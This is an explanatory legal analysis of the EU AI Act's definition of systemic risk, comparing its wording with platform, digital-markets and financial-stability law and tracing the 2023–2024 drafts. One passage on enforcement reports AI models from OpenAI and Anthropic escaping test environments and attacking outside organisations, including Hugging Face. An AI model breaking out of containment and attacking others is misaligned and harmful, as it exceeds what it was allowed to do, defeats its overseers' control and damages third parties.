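# Wording the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk shares with the Digital Services Act and financial regulation

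## The definition and the three bodies of law it resembles

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines "systemic risk". The term applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A company that develops one of the most capable of these models must look for the systemic risks it poses and reduce them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that fails to. The company, and perhaps later the Commission, must therefore decide whether a particular danger, such as a model helping people write malware, is "systemic".

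Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in one dense sentence, and much of its wording is familiar. EU law on online platforms already uses the term "systemic risks", and EU law on digital markets already includes a test of whether a company has a significant impact on the internal market. Financial regulators have used "systemic risk" for longer than either. These older laws serve different purposes and bind different people, so they may not be a sound basis for filling gaps in the AI Act's definition.

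### The four parts of Article 3(65)

The sentence breaks into four parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
2. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", which can come about "due to their reach". Reach is how many people or businesses a model gets to, directly or through products built on it.
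3. The impact can also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The Act names five things that such effects may damage: safety, public health, fundamental rights, public security and society as a whole.
4. Something in all this must be capable of being "propagated at scale across the value chain", the sequence of firms from the developer of a model through those who build on it to those who use the result.

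Much of the difficulty with the definition comes from how its parts connect. The words "due to" introduce both the market reach and the listed harms. Taken literally, the harms are only a second way for a risk to affect the market, so a danger to public health that left the market untouched would fall outside the definition. That would be odd in a law meant to protect health and fundamental rights, which is a reason to treat the harms as a separate way for a risk to qualify as systemic, though that reading fits the grammar less well.

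"Their reach" is also unclear, because "their" could refer to the models or the capabilities. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025), a short note for a compliance-software company, takes it to refer to the capabilities. The closing words about spread along the value chain could qualify the negative effects alone or the risk as a whole. If they qualify only the effects, a risk can meet the definition because of reach without spreading along the value chain.

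Readers also add to the definition. An unsigned web entry, *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, explains the last part as harm that "amplifies through interconnected systems", but these words are not in Article 3(65). The idea is common in writing about bank failures, and readers easily add it because the term is the same.

### What depends on the definition

Under Article 51, a model falls into the regulated category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and an annex lists what it should weigh, including how many businesses and individuals use the model. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer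 arithmetic).

The Act's preamble, in the annotated edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says thresholds like this should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The 10^25 compute threshold is therefore a proxy for all three. The standard of "the most advanced" models rises every few months as models get more capable, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

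A model can therefore be classified as having systemic risk without anyone identifying a risk that meets all four parts of Article 3(65). The definition matters more at two later points.

Article 52 requires a developer whose model crosses the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue at that point that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. Assessing that argument requires a view of what a systemic risk is.

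Article 55 sets the continuing duties. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A broader reading of Article 3(65) gives the provider more dangers to study and pay to reduce. Most relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to do this work, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but signing it does not change what the Act means.

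### The Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and financial-stability law

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs companies that carry or host other people's content online. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as very large because they have at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must carry out this assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

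Article 34 lists four groups of harm rather than giving a general definition of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to mitigate the risks they find, and Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit. The Commission already uses this law against generative AI. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

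The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is about market power. It binds gatekeepers, which are large digital companies that the Commission designates because business users depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of rivals that sell through its service. The penalties can be large. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) mentions an €890 million fine that the Commission announced against Google. This law does not require gatekeepers to assess systemic risks. Its relevance to Article 3(65) is narrower: one of the tests for gatekeeper status concerns a company's impact on the internal market, and the AI Act uses similar language about the Union market.

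EU financial-stability law is the oldest of the three and grew out of the 2008 crisis. Supervisors had watched individual banks but paid too little attention to contagion, in which trouble at one bank brings down others. In 2010 the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. The founding regulation, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board*, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy and the internal market.

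The ESRB ranks systemic risks by priority, issues warnings and recommends remedies. Its recommendations go to public bodies (member states, supervisors and the Commission), which must comply or explain why they haven't. It gives no orders to banks, whose duties to hold capital are set out in separate legislation. Under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the private company does the first assessment of systemic risk, so the financial model differs in who assesses the risks as well as in which risks they look for.

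### Recitals, trilogues and the two courts

The AI Act's 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs in its preamble, explain its articles but do not themselves create obligations. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and the dissemination of illegal or false content. These examples help interpret the harms listed in Article 3(65), but a recital cannot override the article it explains.

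The Act's successive drafts are another resource. They show which words were added and removed, but seldom why, because Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission usually settle the text of an EU law in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. For the AI Act, the Council fixed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. According to European Sources Online, they reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

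The two EU courts in Luxembourg have the final say on what the definition means. A company can challenge a Commission decision against it in the General Court. The Court of Justice, the higher court, hears appeals on points of law and answers questions about EU law from national courts. Neither court appears to have interpreted Article 3(65) so far.

### The position in December 2026

Parliament and Council have amended the AI Act once, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation left the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) as adopted in 2024, along with Articles 51 and 55. In Article 3, it rewrote only the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions for smaller companies.

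The legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" because, according to a recital to the amendments, the old one lacked the necessary clarity. They made no such complaint about "systemic risk", but this is weak evidence that they were satisfied with that definition, because it was barely under consideration. The amendments dealt mainly with high-risk AI systems, a separate category of products with its own rules, and postponed most of those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

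The amendments tied the AI Act more closely to platform law. Recital 32 makes the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act the first point of entry for assessing an AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform. It justifies central supervision by citing the "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms" of such platforms. This gives only limited support for reading the two laws together, because the recital is about AI systems, the finished products, while Article 3(65) is about the models inside them. The recital also keeps the two regimes partly separate, since authorities may use information they gather under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

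Enforcement has barely begun. Providers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission official told Soares that the Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

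The first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission's public position was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

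Part of the dispute is whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had already contested in October whether the Act covers internal research, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

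Soares calls the Hugging Face breach a real-world example of the type of systemic risk the Act was designed to address. If the Act does apply, that seems right on the capabilities part of Article 3(65), since breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems takes a very capable model. The harm to security is plausible too. The market impact is less certain, and one of the Commission's questions was whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. Spread is even harder to establish, because the models went straight from the laboratory to their targets, and no firm had built a product on them or passed anything on to a customer. The words "across the value chain" suggest a risk that spreads with the product, but Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development, which suggests that an escape during testing should be able to count.

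## Which phrases match and which do not

Most of the familiar wording in Article 3(65) also appears in the Digital Services Act's list of harms. The phrase about impact on the Union market resembles a line in the Digital Markets Act. Financial-stability law shares much less wording with the definition than the term "systemic risk" suggests. The two parts that narrow the definition most, the link to high-impact capabilities and the spread across the value chain, have no counterpart in any of these laws.

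This section compares the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* (the official online edition) with Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act (the Council of the European Union's final text), Article 3(1) of the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), and Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). A phrase is "identical" if one of these provisions uses the same words for the same thing, and "close" if a word or two differs. Similar words that appear only in a recital do not raise the grade.

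| Phrase in Article 3(65) | Nearest wording in the older laws | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "systemic risk" | "systemic risks" (Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)); "systemic risk" (ESRB Regulation, Article 2(c)) | Identical |
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models | None | Without counterpart |
| "significant impact on the Union market" | "significant impact on the internal market" (Digital Markets Act, Article 3(1)(a)) | Close |
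| "due to their reach" | "significant reach" (Digital Services Act, recital 76 only) | Without counterpart |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(b) to (d)) | Close |
| "public health" | "public health" (Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(d)) | Identical |
| "safety" | "safety online" (Digital Services Act, recital 79 only) | Without counterpart |
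| "public security" | "public security" (Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(c)) | Identical |
| "fundamental rights" | "fundamental rights" (Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(b)) | Identical |
| "the society as a whole" | "societal risks" (Digital Services Act, recital 76 only) | Without counterpart |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | None | Without counterpart |

### The added word "reasonably"

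Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act lists four categories of systemic risk, and three of them use the phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects". One covers fundamental rights, another covers civic discourse, elections and public security, and the third covers a group of concerns that includes public health. The remaining category is the dissemination of illegal content, which counts as a systemic risk with no mention of further effects. Article 3(65) of the AI Act uses the same phrase but adds "reasonably" before "foreseeable".

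The European Commission's *Recital 110*, on risks from models, includes "reasonably" both times it uses the phrase. Recital 120, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, omits the word when it describes what the Digital Services Act requires of platforms. The AI Act therefore uses different wording for the risks of models and the risks of platforms. The difference looks deliberate, although the two recitals may come from different drafters at different stages of the negotiation.

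The closest source for "reasonably" is the AI Act itself. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system in a way that is not in line with its intended purpose, but that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The neighbouring definitions include "conformity assessment", "CE marking" and "market surveillance authority", which are terms from EU product regulation. CMPF, a media-freedom research centre at the European University Institute, describes the Act's approach as oriented towards product safety. "Reasonably" therefore likely comes from product-safety law, but this is an inference from the surrounding terms.

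Article 3(13) is also an imperfect model for Article 3(65). It covers finished AI systems, and it uses "reasonably foreseeable" to describe how people behave, while Article 3(65) uses it to describe harm. A closer parallel is the European Union's July 2026 ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply to a system not intended for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design and the safeguards are inadequate. This wording came too late to show what the legislators of 2024 meant, but it does suggest that "reasonably foreseeable" is the AI Act's normal way of setting the standard.

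The word "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable" gives a provider slightly more room to argue that a harm was not foreseeable. The provider could concede that somebody might have imagined the harm but argue that a careful developer would not have expected it. This argument works only for harms that have not yet happened, because "actual" effects count whether or not anyone foresaw them.

### The protected interests

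Public health, public security and fundamental rights appear in both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 34(1) of the DSA refers to the "protection" of public health and the "exercise" of fundamental rights, but these additions hardly change the meaning. A larger difference is that it lists seven rights from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, while Article 3(65) of the AI Act lists none. The seven are human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. The list begins with "in particular", so it leaves room for other rights, and both laws can in principle cover the whole Charter.

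The word "safety" does not appear in Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act, although Recital 79 mentions the influence of very large platforms on "safety online", which is a narrower idea. The AI Act's aims, by contrast, include a high level of protection of "health, safety and fundamental rights", as the first recital of the July 2026 amendments restates. The list in Article 3(65) seems to mix the two vocabularies, with "public health" and "public security" matching platform law and "safety" matching the AI Act's aims. If so, the rest of the AI Act is the better guide to what "safety" means. For example, its definition of "safety component" refers to the "health and safety of persons or property", which fits an industrial accident better than abuse on a social network.

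"The society as a whole" has only loose matches. Recital 76 of the Digital Services Act refers to "societal risks" from very large platforms, and recital 79 to "societal and economic harm". CMPF reports a general view that systemic risks under that Act are those that affect society at large. Harm to society therefore describes the Act's whole list of risks, whereas in Article 3(65) it is a separate, broad item that can include harms that fit none of the other four.

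### The market impact and reach

The closest match for "significant impact on the Union market" is the first condition for gatekeeper status in Article 3(1)(a) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires a company to have "a significant impact on the internal market". The AI Act attributes the impact to the risk rather than to a company.

The Digital Markets Act uses numerical thresholds to presume that a company has a significant impact. The company must offer the same core platform service, such as a search engine or an app store, in at least three member states. It must also have either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. These thresholds measure business size, which is a poor measure of whether a risk is significant, because a company can exceed them without harming anyone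 and a small company can develop a dangerous model. The Act's better-known thresholds, 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users, belong to a separate condition about whether a service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

The other difference is that the AI Act says "Union market" instead of "internal market". The two phrases probably refer to the same market. The July 2026 amendments describe the Act's purpose as improving the functioning of the "internal market", and nothing in Article 3 suggests that the legislators meant a smaller market when they defined systemic risk. Elsewhere in Article 3, however, "Union market" is where companies supply AI systems and models, so a literal reader could take the phrase to mean only the European market for AI products, which would leave out damage to hospitals or banks.

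"Reach" is closer to the wording of the Digital Services Act, though only in its recitals. Recital 76 treats a platform as having "significant reach" at 45 million recipients, about 10% of the EU's population. Recital 78 connects a fast-growing user base with "the related impact on the internal market". Article 3(65) likewise has reach leading to market impact. The Digital Markets Act has the closest phrase for the impact, but the Digital Services Act's recitals come closer to explaining how it arises.

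Recital 110 also counts against the view, in Sayssa's compliance note, that "their reach" in Article 3(65) means the reach of the capabilities. It states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", which treats the two as separate properties of a model.

### The financial definitions

In 2010, Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation defined systemic risk as a "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy" (the part of the economy that produces goods and services, as opposed to finance). The 2019 amendment, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)538*, kept the first half and rewrote the second. The affected real economy can now be that of a single member state, but the consequences must also extend to the functioning of the internal market. The European Union's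 November 2025 consolidated text still has this wording.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the financial, platform and AI concepts in detail but still quotes the 2010 text as the ESRB definition. The difference could matter to anyone arguing by analogy that severe economic damage in one country can make a risk systemic. Only the 2019 wording gives that argument some support, and it still requires consequences for the internal market as well.

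The glossary of the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, has a variant from banking regulation. It describes the same risk of disruption and the same serious consequences, but for "the financial system and the real economy", and it doesn't mention the internal market. The entry gives no source, so anyone using it in an argument about EU law would first need to check it against the EU's banking directive (2013/36/EU).

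The AI Act's definition and the ESRB's both use the term "systemic risk" and cover effects on the internal market. The banking variant shares only the term with the AI Act's definition. The words "disruption", "serious" and "real economy" do not appear in Article 3(65).

Although Article 3(65) of the AI Act omits "serious", severity is still part of every assessment under both laws. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider the same two factors. But Article 3(65) sets no minimum severity for the listed harms. Its only threshold word, "significant", applies to the market impact. If the harms are a separate way for a risk to qualify, they have no express threshold.

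A deeper difference is that only the financial definition identifies the system at risk. Article 2(b) of the ESRB Regulation defines the financial system as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures, and Article 2(c) covers disruptions there that could damage the wider economy. In Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the system could be the Union market, society or the value chain, and the choice affects what a provider has to study. The Digital Services Act gives little help because it has a similar gap. Hacker and colleagues discuss earlier criticism that it leaves unclear whether the "system" is a recommendation algorithm, a whole platform or the digital environment around it.

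### Capabilities and the value chain

Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas none of the older laws uses capability to determine where a risk comes from or whom the rules cover. The Digital Services Act covers risks from the "design or functioning" of a service or from its use, and applies its strictest duties according to user numbers. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies based on their size and market position. The ESRB definition differs most from Article 3(65), because under it all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree".

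Hacker and colleagues object to this part of the definition. They argue that discrimination, manipulation and false output can come from many models, and can cause widespread disruption even if the model is not among the most advanced. They add that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk in finance, which concentrates on how the parts of a system interact. This is a fair criticism of the legislators' choice, but the further the capability link departs from financial thinking, the less financial law can help interpret it.

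Spread across the value chain is harder to assess, because finance has a similar idea but uses different words. Neither version of Article 2(c) mentions contagion, but the ESRB Regulation's recitals refer to "contagion risk" and to the "interconnectedness" of financial institutions and markets. The nearest match in wording is academic. Hacker and colleagues quote the legal scholar Schwarcz, who defines systemic risk by successive losses "along a chain of institutions or markets". This is close to Article 3(65), but it is not the ESRB's definition, and the links in Schwarcz's chain are firms that suffer losses one after another. The firms in a value chain supply one another, so a flaw in a model can reach thousands of customers without any of the firms in between failing.

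Article 34(2) of the Digital Services Act concerns a different kind of spread. It requires platforms to analyse the "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content, which passes from user to user rather than along a chain of suppliers. The AI Act's own definitions are more useful for understanding the value chain. Article 3(68) describes a "downstream provider" as a company that builds an AI model into its own system, and a model's faults could spread through such companies.

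### Words missing from the definition and their return in recital 110

Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act names several harms that Article 3(65) of the AI Act does not. Recital 110 of the AI Act includes some of them, along with some of the wording from financial regulation. The recital's list is not exhaustive, since it introduces its examples with "include, but are not limited to".

| Wording missing from Article 3(65) | Nearest wording in recital 110 |
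|---|---|
| "dissemination of illegal content" (Digital Services Act) | "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" |
| "civic discourse" (Digital Services Act) | None |
| "electoral processes" (Digital Services Act) | "democratic processes" |
| "gender-based violence" (Digital Services Act) | None |
| "minors" (Digital Services Act) | None |
| "physical and mental well-being" (Digital Services Act) | None |
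| "disruption" (ESRB Regulation) | "disruptions of critical sectors" |
| "serious negative consequences" (ESRB Regulation; also Digital Services Act, Article 34(1)(d)) | "serious consequences to public health and safety" |
| "real economy" (ESRB Regulation) | None; "economic security" is the nearest |

"Democratic processes" echoes the Digital Services Act, which uses those words in recital 82 alongside civic discourse and elections. "Serious" is weaker evidence of where the wording came from, because the ESRB definition and Article 34(1)(d) of the Digital Services Act both contain "serious negative consequences". The similar phrase in recital 110 of the AI Act could come from either law or from neither.

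The last item in recital 110 is the closest to contagion. It describes an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. The recital lists this as one example among many, including weapons development and cyberattacks, so the wording supports treating cascades as one kind of systemic risk but not requiring a cascade in every case.

Article 3(65) can cover a harm without naming it. Harm to children is the clearest case, since the article covers fundamental rights and the Digital Services Act counts the rights of the child among them. Gender-based violence may be covered in a similar way. A recital to the July 2026 amendments describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence, in particular against women, and treats AI systems that generate them as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The recital is about a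 ban on certain AI systems, but in it the legislators placed this harm under interests that Article 3(65) also protects. Individual well-being is harder to include because Article 34(1)(d) refers to the well-being of "the person", while Article 3(65) refers to public health. One user's distress would need to be part of a wider pattern or affect a fundamental right.

### What the resemblance can prove

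The shared wording is good evidence that the AI Act's drafters drew on the Digital Services Act. The protected interests alone would not show this, because "public health" and "public security" are stock phrases of EU law. The Digital Services Act itself uses the pair again in Article 36, for emergencies such as wars and pandemics. "Actual or foreseeable negative effects" is a more unusual phrase, and two sets of drafters are unlikely to have independently attached it to the same three interests under the same heading of systemic risk. Recital 120 of the AI Act also cites the Digital Services Act by number and describes its risk assessment duty. The evidence that the drafters borrowed from the ESRB Regulation is much weaker, because it depends mainly on a term that platform law already used.

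The same phrase can mean different things in different laws. In the Digital Markets Act, "significant impact" on the market refers to turnover and market value, which it cannot mean in a definition of risk. CMPF similarly argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act share the concept of systemic risk but define and apply it differently. Whether a court may carry a meaning from one law to another depends on the purpose and context of each, not on shared wording alone.

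An argument that depends on a small difference in wording, such as "reasonably", or "Union" in place of "internal", should also hold in other language versions, because the AI Act is equally authentic in all 24 official languages of the EU. The drafts may show when a word was added, and sometimes whether it replaced another.

The larger differences in wording give firmer guidance. Article 3(65) does not require "serious" harm to the economy, or harm that spreads from firm to firm as in a run of bank failures. The term "systemic risk" cannot by itself justify adding either condition, because the Digital Services Act uses the same term for a list of harms that requires neither.

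## How the wording changed between November 2023 and the final text

The definition changed in two steps. Between 28 November and 6 December 2023, drafters replaced wording close to the ESRB's definition with wording close to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Four smaller edits followed between 26 January and 13 March 2024, after the political deal. One changed "and with actual" effects to "or due to actual" effects, and another removed "at Union level". No drafter appears to have publicly explained either step.

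| Element | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024 | 13 March 2024 and the published Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk" |
| Economic impact | "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" | "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" | "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" |
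| Link to the harms | "including risks to" | "and with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on" | "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on" |
| Protected interests | society as a whole, national security, public policy, public health | public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | unchanged from December |
| Spread | none | "propagated at scale across the value chain" | unchanged from December |

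### Before the first known draft

Parliament and the Council began the final talks without a category of systemic risk for AI models. Parliament's June 2023 position required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes systemic risk as a new category that the December deal introduced.

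The rules first resembled platform law in their structure. Before any written draft existed, negotiators backed a plan to put extra constraints on the biggest AI systems, and Gulf News compared the plan to the tiers of the Digital Services Act. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that talks broke down on 10 November after larger member states tried to withdraw it, and that France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers, and this became the basis for further talks, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

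The Commission's text may have been the first to define systemic risk. DLA Piper quotes the Commission's definitions of a general-purpose AI model and a general-purpose AI system, and the Council's draft nine days later repeats both almost word for word. The Council may have taken its definition of systemic risk from the Commission's text too. In January 2024, however, Kutterer described that text as not publicly available, so it remains uncertain who wrote the definition.

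### The November definition and the ESRB formula

The earliest public definition is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. It defines "systemic risk at Union level" as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities "with the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society as a whole.

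The matching words in the ESRB definition are "with the potential to have serious negative consequences", and what may suffer them is the internal market and the real economy. Both texts name a risk, its "potential", a "serious negative" result and the affected part of the economy, in the same order. The November draft has "cause" instead of "have" and "impact" instead of "consequences". Its phrase "products, capital and services" could be a loose paraphrase of "internal market", since goods, services and capital are three of the four things that move freely in the EU's internal market (the fourth is people).

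The November draft omits the first half of the ESRB definition. It mentions neither disruption nor a financial system, and the risk comes from what a model can do. The harms it lists, "national security, public policy and public health", aren't financial either. They resemble the grounds on which the EU treaties let member states restrict free movement, which are public policy, public security and public health. The drafters seem to have combined a financial formula with the general vocabulary of internal-market law.

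Under another definition in the same note, the most capable models may raise systemic risks because their outputs "may not be known and understood" when a company develops and releases them. This explanation has no parallel in the ESRB definition and was gone by 6 December.

### Market impact as a separate test

In November 2023, the words about market impact and reach were in the rule for classifying models rather than in the definition of systemic risk. Under the Council of the European Union's draft, a model fell into the regulated category if it had high-impact capabilities or "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and to have a significant market impact if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could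 therefore enter the category through its commercial success alone.

This test almost certainly came from the Digital Markets Act. It repeats that Act's first condition for gatekeeper status word for word and uses the same figure of 10,000 business users. The procedure also matches, since a provider could present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," its model posed no systemic risks even though it met the requirements. Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act uses the same words for a company that contests gatekeeper status.

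The November rule is also evidence that "reach" in the final definition means the model's reach. In the rule, "it" and "its" can only refer to the model, and the drafts contain no sign that anyone deliberately changed that meaning later.

### The replacement of 6 December

Version 4 of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, published by the think tank Open Future, dates from 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters reported that a leaked compromise with an exemption for open-source AI was circulating among lawmakers the next morning.

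Version 4 contains almost all of the final definition. It no longer includes "serious negative impact on products, capital and services". The risk must instead have a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach", and also have "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on five protected interests. "Public health" and "the society as a whole" were already in the November text, and "safety", "public security" and "fundamental rights" are new.

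The new interests could have come from more than one source. The Digital Services Act lists public security and fundamental rights, but Parliament's June 2023 list also included safety and fundamental rights. "Public security" may have replaced "national security", which fit awkwardly in a law that excludes national security from its scope.

The market-impact test moved from the classification rule into the definition. A model now entered the category only through its capabilities or through a decision by the AI Office, and the capability threshold was lowered to 10^25 operations. The number of business users became one of the criteria for the AI Office's decision, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Kutterer, who analysed a version that the presidency distributed on 7 December, found that it kept the presumption at 10,000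 business users, but only as a factor in designation.

Even after the move, Version 4 lets the AI Office designate a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although the old point b), on market impact, is gone and the new point b) is the designation power itself. Article 51 of the published Act corrects the cross-reference but still covers models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), which mentions only capabilities. The word "impact" makes sense there as a remnant of the deleted market-impact test.

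"Its reach" also stopped making grammatical sense. The subject of the sentence was a model in the classification rule but is a risk in the new definition, so "its reach" appears to mean the reach of the risk. It looks like somebody moved the phrase without adjusting it.

Version 4 also added the phrase "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The nearest earlier wording is in the November note, in an article on codes of practice under which risk management should reflect how risks "may emerge and materialize along the AI value chain". The drafters therefore already had the idea of a value chain in their own text and did not need to take it from platform or financial law.

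Beside the definition, version 4 has a "clarifying recital" that became recital 110. The recital attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches", and much of that list closely follows the G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which dates from October 2023. This includes the "chain reaction", the passage in the AI Act that most resembles financial contagion. The recital also mentions disruptions of critical sectors and threats to economic security, which might likewise suggest financial regulation.

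The December recital also mentioned the spread of illegal, false, discriminatory and "otherwise harmful" content. The final recital omits "otherwise harmful". This slightly weakens the argument that lawful, accurate and non-discriminatory content can create a systemic risk merely because it is harmful, though the recital's examples are not exhaustive.

### Four edits after the political deal

After the deal, the December definition reappeared unchanged as Article 3(44d) in the text that the presidency sent to the ambassadors on 26 January, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to the covering note, technical work that month was meant to align the recitals with the articles, which suggests that the negotiators regarded the articles as settled.

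On 13 March, Parliament voted on a different definition, now numbered Article 3(65). The text appears in the Council of the European Union's report on the outcome of the vote, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2024). The defined term is now just "systemic risk", and the new text changes "internal market" to "Union market", "its reach" to "their reach", and "and with actual" to "or due to actual". The published Act has the same wording.

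Three of these edits look like tidying. The Act often refers to "systemic risk" without "at Union level", so the shorter term fits more of its provisions. The duty in Article 55 still covers systemic risks "at Union level", so the geographical limit remains where it matters most to a provider. "Union market" matches other definitions in Article 3. It replaced "internal market", so if it meant only the market for AI products, the legislators would have greatly narrowed the definition at this late stage without comment. "Their reach" corrects a grammatical error introduced by the December move.

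Under the December wording, a risk had to have a significant market impact through reach and also have negative effects on one of the protected interests. Kutterer read it that way in January 2024, treating negative effects as necessary for a risk to be systemic. The final text changed "and with" to "or due to", which made reach and negative effects alternatives.

The edit also created the two main difficulties in the final sentence. In December, the harms were a separate condition, with nothing to suggest that they counted only if they affected the market. The second "due to" made them grammatically a cause of market impact. The December wording supports reading the harms as independent of the market, but it doesn't show that the negotiators had agreed that harms would be enough without reach, because it required both.

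The other difficulty is whether every systemic risk must be able to spread along the value chain. The definition's closing words, which set this requirement, could apply to the negative effects or to the whole risk. In December the choice hardly mattered, because every systemic risk had to have negative effects, so spread was necessary on either reading. Once reach became an alternative to those effects, a risk that qualified through reach would not have to meet the requirement if the closing words applied only to the effects. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the closing words never changed.

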